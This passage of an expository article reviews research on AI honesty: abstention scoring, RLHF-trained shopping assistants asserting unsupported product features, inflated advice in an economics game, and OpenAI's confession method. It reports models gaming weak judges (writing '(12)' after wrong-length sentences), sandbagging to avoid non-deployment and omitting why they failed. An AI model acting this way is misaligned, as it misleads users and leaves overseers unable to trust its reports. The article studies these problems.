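If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p. A model that is right 60% of the time earns 0.68 on average if it says 60% and 0.635 if it says 90%. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) points out this connection between abstention scores and proper scoring rules, which reward a forecaster for stating true probabilities.

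The derivation assumes that training preserves the penalty, but GRPO may not. In a group of two, the size of the gap between the scores doesn't affect the advantages. Relative to "I don't know", a correct answer therefore gains as much as a wrong answer loses, so answering has the higher expected advantage whenever p is above 0.5, whether the penalty is 1, 3 or 9. The threshold returns to t in very large groups, or at any group size if GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

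The rule also treats all errors as equally bad and covers only three kinds of response. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real responses include hedged answers, answers that omit a doubtful detail, and questions. The threshold is useful only if the policy estimates p reasonably well and acts on that estimate.

### Whether models respond to the threshold

Kalai and colleagues intended the rule for evaluations, and they want the prompt to state it so that a model can adjust. In the 2026 paper, they asked four leading models of late 2025 4,326 factual questions. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They abstained more when the stated threshold was higher, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by never answering.

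The experiment also shows how much the scoring rule affects which models look better. The researchers tried a simple remedy for false answers, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. On accuracy alone, with no stated rule, the remedy lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who selects models by accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, the remedy raised the score from 0.18 to 0.30.

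A model that abstains more isn't necessarily following the threshold. Moon tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 0.75, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. Adding one line that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell slightly, by 0.8 percentage points.

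Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was correct and asked whether to give it. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly. Two larger models scored 0.46 and 0.31, but still hardly changed how often they abstained on real questions. Larger models may use their confidence more. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that confidence predicted when Gemma 27B abstained, although when given no threshold, the model kept answering until its confidence fell to about 39%.

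Training helped only partly. Moon fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on examples of when to answer at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient threshold of 0.3, which it hadn't seen in training. At 0.75 it answered 1%, but this rose to more than 93% when Moon added the line "Keep your reply to a few words". Training on four thresholds gave a more sensible pattern, with 64% answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, but this was a single run and the pattern still didn't hold when the line was added.

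This was supervised training on examples. Moon's review of earlier work covers reinforcement learning on the penalty itself. Wu and colleagues put the threshold in the prompt and found that decisions were still insensitive to it after reinforcement learning. Mohamadi and colleagues had more success by training a separate model for each penalty. A policy may therefore learn one fixed level of caution more easily than it learns to adjust its caution to the prompt.

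A fixed penalty may also lead the policy to stop answering. Moon cites Che and colleagues, who found that training can collapse to constant abstention. If a correct answer scores 1, a wrong answer −3 and abstaining 0, a policy that is right 30% of the time on some type of question averages −1.8 by answering, so abstaining is better. But once the policy abstains every time, it no longer samples any answers, so it can't learn to answer better.

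One alternative is to apply the threshold outside the model. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was correct, used labelled examples to convert the reply into a probability, and kept the answer only if this probability exceeded the threshold. The share of questions answered then fell as it should, from 46% at a threshold of 0.5 to 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. But the conversion didn't transfer well. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and used it on another with a threshold of 0.75, the result was worse than never answering.

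### When users prefer good news

The abstention rule deals with what a model doesn't know. A harder conflict arises when the model has the relevant information but the user would be happier with a different answer. Liang and colleagues tested this conflict with a shopping assistant that can see product details the user can't. The user asks for a product with a certain feature, such as 5G support. In a third of the 3,600 scenarios, the assistant can see that the cheapest product has the feature, in a third it can see that the product lacks it, and in a third it has no information about the feature.

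One study compared small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. Another language model classified each assistant's claims about the feature. The results for Llama-3-8b were as follows.

| What the assistant's information says | Claims the feature is present, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unknown | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

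The information the assistant had supported 73% of its positive claims before RLHF but only 39% afterwards, so a shopper told that a phone had 5G could no longer rely on that claim.

Liang and colleagues also tried to find out whether the model had become confused or had stopped reporting what it knew. They estimated its belief from the probabilities it gave to the options in a multiple-choice question about the feature, and compared this with its claims to the user. They measure indifference to truth as

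1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between belief and claim. If claims follow beliefs closely, the value is near 0. It is also near 0 if the model systematically says the opposite of what it believes, because a liar has to keep track of the truth. A value near 1 means that claims have little to do with beliefs. After RLHF the model made positive claims much more often even where its estimated belief was low, which suggests that it mostly stopped reporting what it knew. The estimate of belief is indirect, though, since a model may answer a multiple-choice question differently from how it would treat the same information in conversation.

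The models were small and dated even in 2025, and their reward had no honesty component, so the experiment doesn't measure how well one would work. It does suggest that a judge scoring honesty would need to see the information the assistant has. The researchers could easily detect the false claims because they had written the product details themselves. A judge who saw only the conversation, as the shopper does, would have had no reason to mark those claims down, and giving honesty a larger weight wouldn't change that.

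An assistant can also distort the truth without being trained on satisfaction. Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, tested language models in a standard economics game in which an adviser knows a number and gains if the listener acts on a somewhat higher one. Theory predicts that the adviser will name only a rough range. The models instead revealed nearly everything but added a roughly constant amount, which was larger when they had a larger stake in the outcome. The inflated number would mislead a listener who took it at face value, though one who knew the bias could subtract it. The models behaved almost the same whether they were told to be honest or to maximise their payoff.

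### A separate reward for confessing

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) tests a way to stop honesty from competing with helpfulness in a summed reward. After answering, the model writes a second output, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions and goals that the answer should have met, assesses whether the answer met each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

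One reward model scores the answer on the usual mix of qualities, such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. A separate one scores only the confession's honesty. OpenAI never combines these two scores, whereas it does combine the helpfulness and safety scores in its safe-completion training. The confession's reward applies only to the confession and doesn't affect the reward for the answer.

Suppose a policy can't solve a programming task but can trick the tests and earn the full point. If it lost that point by admitting the trick, it would earn more by staying silent. With separate rewards, it keeps the point for the answer and earns another for admitting the trick. This rewards confession but doesn't discourage cheating, so OpenAI presents the method as a way to detect bad behaviour, not to prevent it.

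Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, accept that a policy could trick the confession judge too, but argue that honesty should usually be easier. On a hard task, a policy may have a 10% chance of succeeding honestly and a 50% chance of tricking the task judge, so it learns to cheat. In the confession, it can either deny cheating or show how it cheated. If a denial fools the confession judge half the time and an honest account convinces it more often, the honest account earns more reward. An account of cheating is also easy to check, because the judge only has to verify one specific claim instead of searching the whole answer for faults.

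OpenAI tested this by training a model with a deliberately weak judge scoring both its answers and its confessions. One task was to write a letter in which the sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" after sentences of other lengths. The judge became worse at detecting failures in the answers during training, but the confessions became more accurate, and by the end they reported nearly every failure.

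In the main experiment, OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. This seems to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of cases, it would have failed to admit 22% of its misbehaviour.

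OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Such a confession is false but not deceptive, so the method comes closer to rewarding non-deception than most methods do. However, it covers only the model's account of its own conduct, so a confession can be honest even when the answer it describes misled the user.

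### Whether confessions would survive stronger training

Barak and colleagues later compared a model's confessions before and after a newer training run. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to say it had failed a particular objective, whereas the model before the run more often said it was unsure.

The exception was a test of sandbagging, which means doing badly on purpose. The model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50%. After training, its confessions on this test appeared to get worse. Barak and colleagues found that most of the failures were borderline cases in which the model admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say that it had done so to avoid crossing the threshold. This is only one test, but their argument would predict trouble here, because a judge can easily verify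 that an answer is wrong but not why the model gave it. A full confession may therefore earn no more reward than a partial one.

Honest confessions therefore earn more reward only as long as the judge accepts true accounts more often than false ones, and this could change as training gets stronger. A more capable policy may write more convincing denials and misbehave in ways that are harder to explain to a judge. OpenAI used relatively little computation and data, and says it doesn't yet know whether the results will hold at a larger scale. Because the confession judge doesn't need to know the truth in advance, Barak and colleagues hope to add confessions to all of the company's reinforcement learning, which would be a much harder test.

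Even when the rewards are kept separate, both update the same parameters. *Split Personality Training* (2026) objects that teaching a model to confess could make its ordinary answers worse. Its method trains honest reporting in a small set of added parameters that are switched off while the model writes its answer, so this training can't change the answer.

Even an honest confession may miss something important, because its fixed format asks about compliance with instructions. Barak and colleagues note that a model might answer every question truthfully and still leave out a problem that nobody thought to ask about. Reading the model's reasoning may reveal more in such cases. In their tests, a monitoring system often did worse at detecting what had influenced an answer when they gave it the confession instead of the reasoning. However, many of those tests concerned hints and biases, which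 a confession isn't designed to report.
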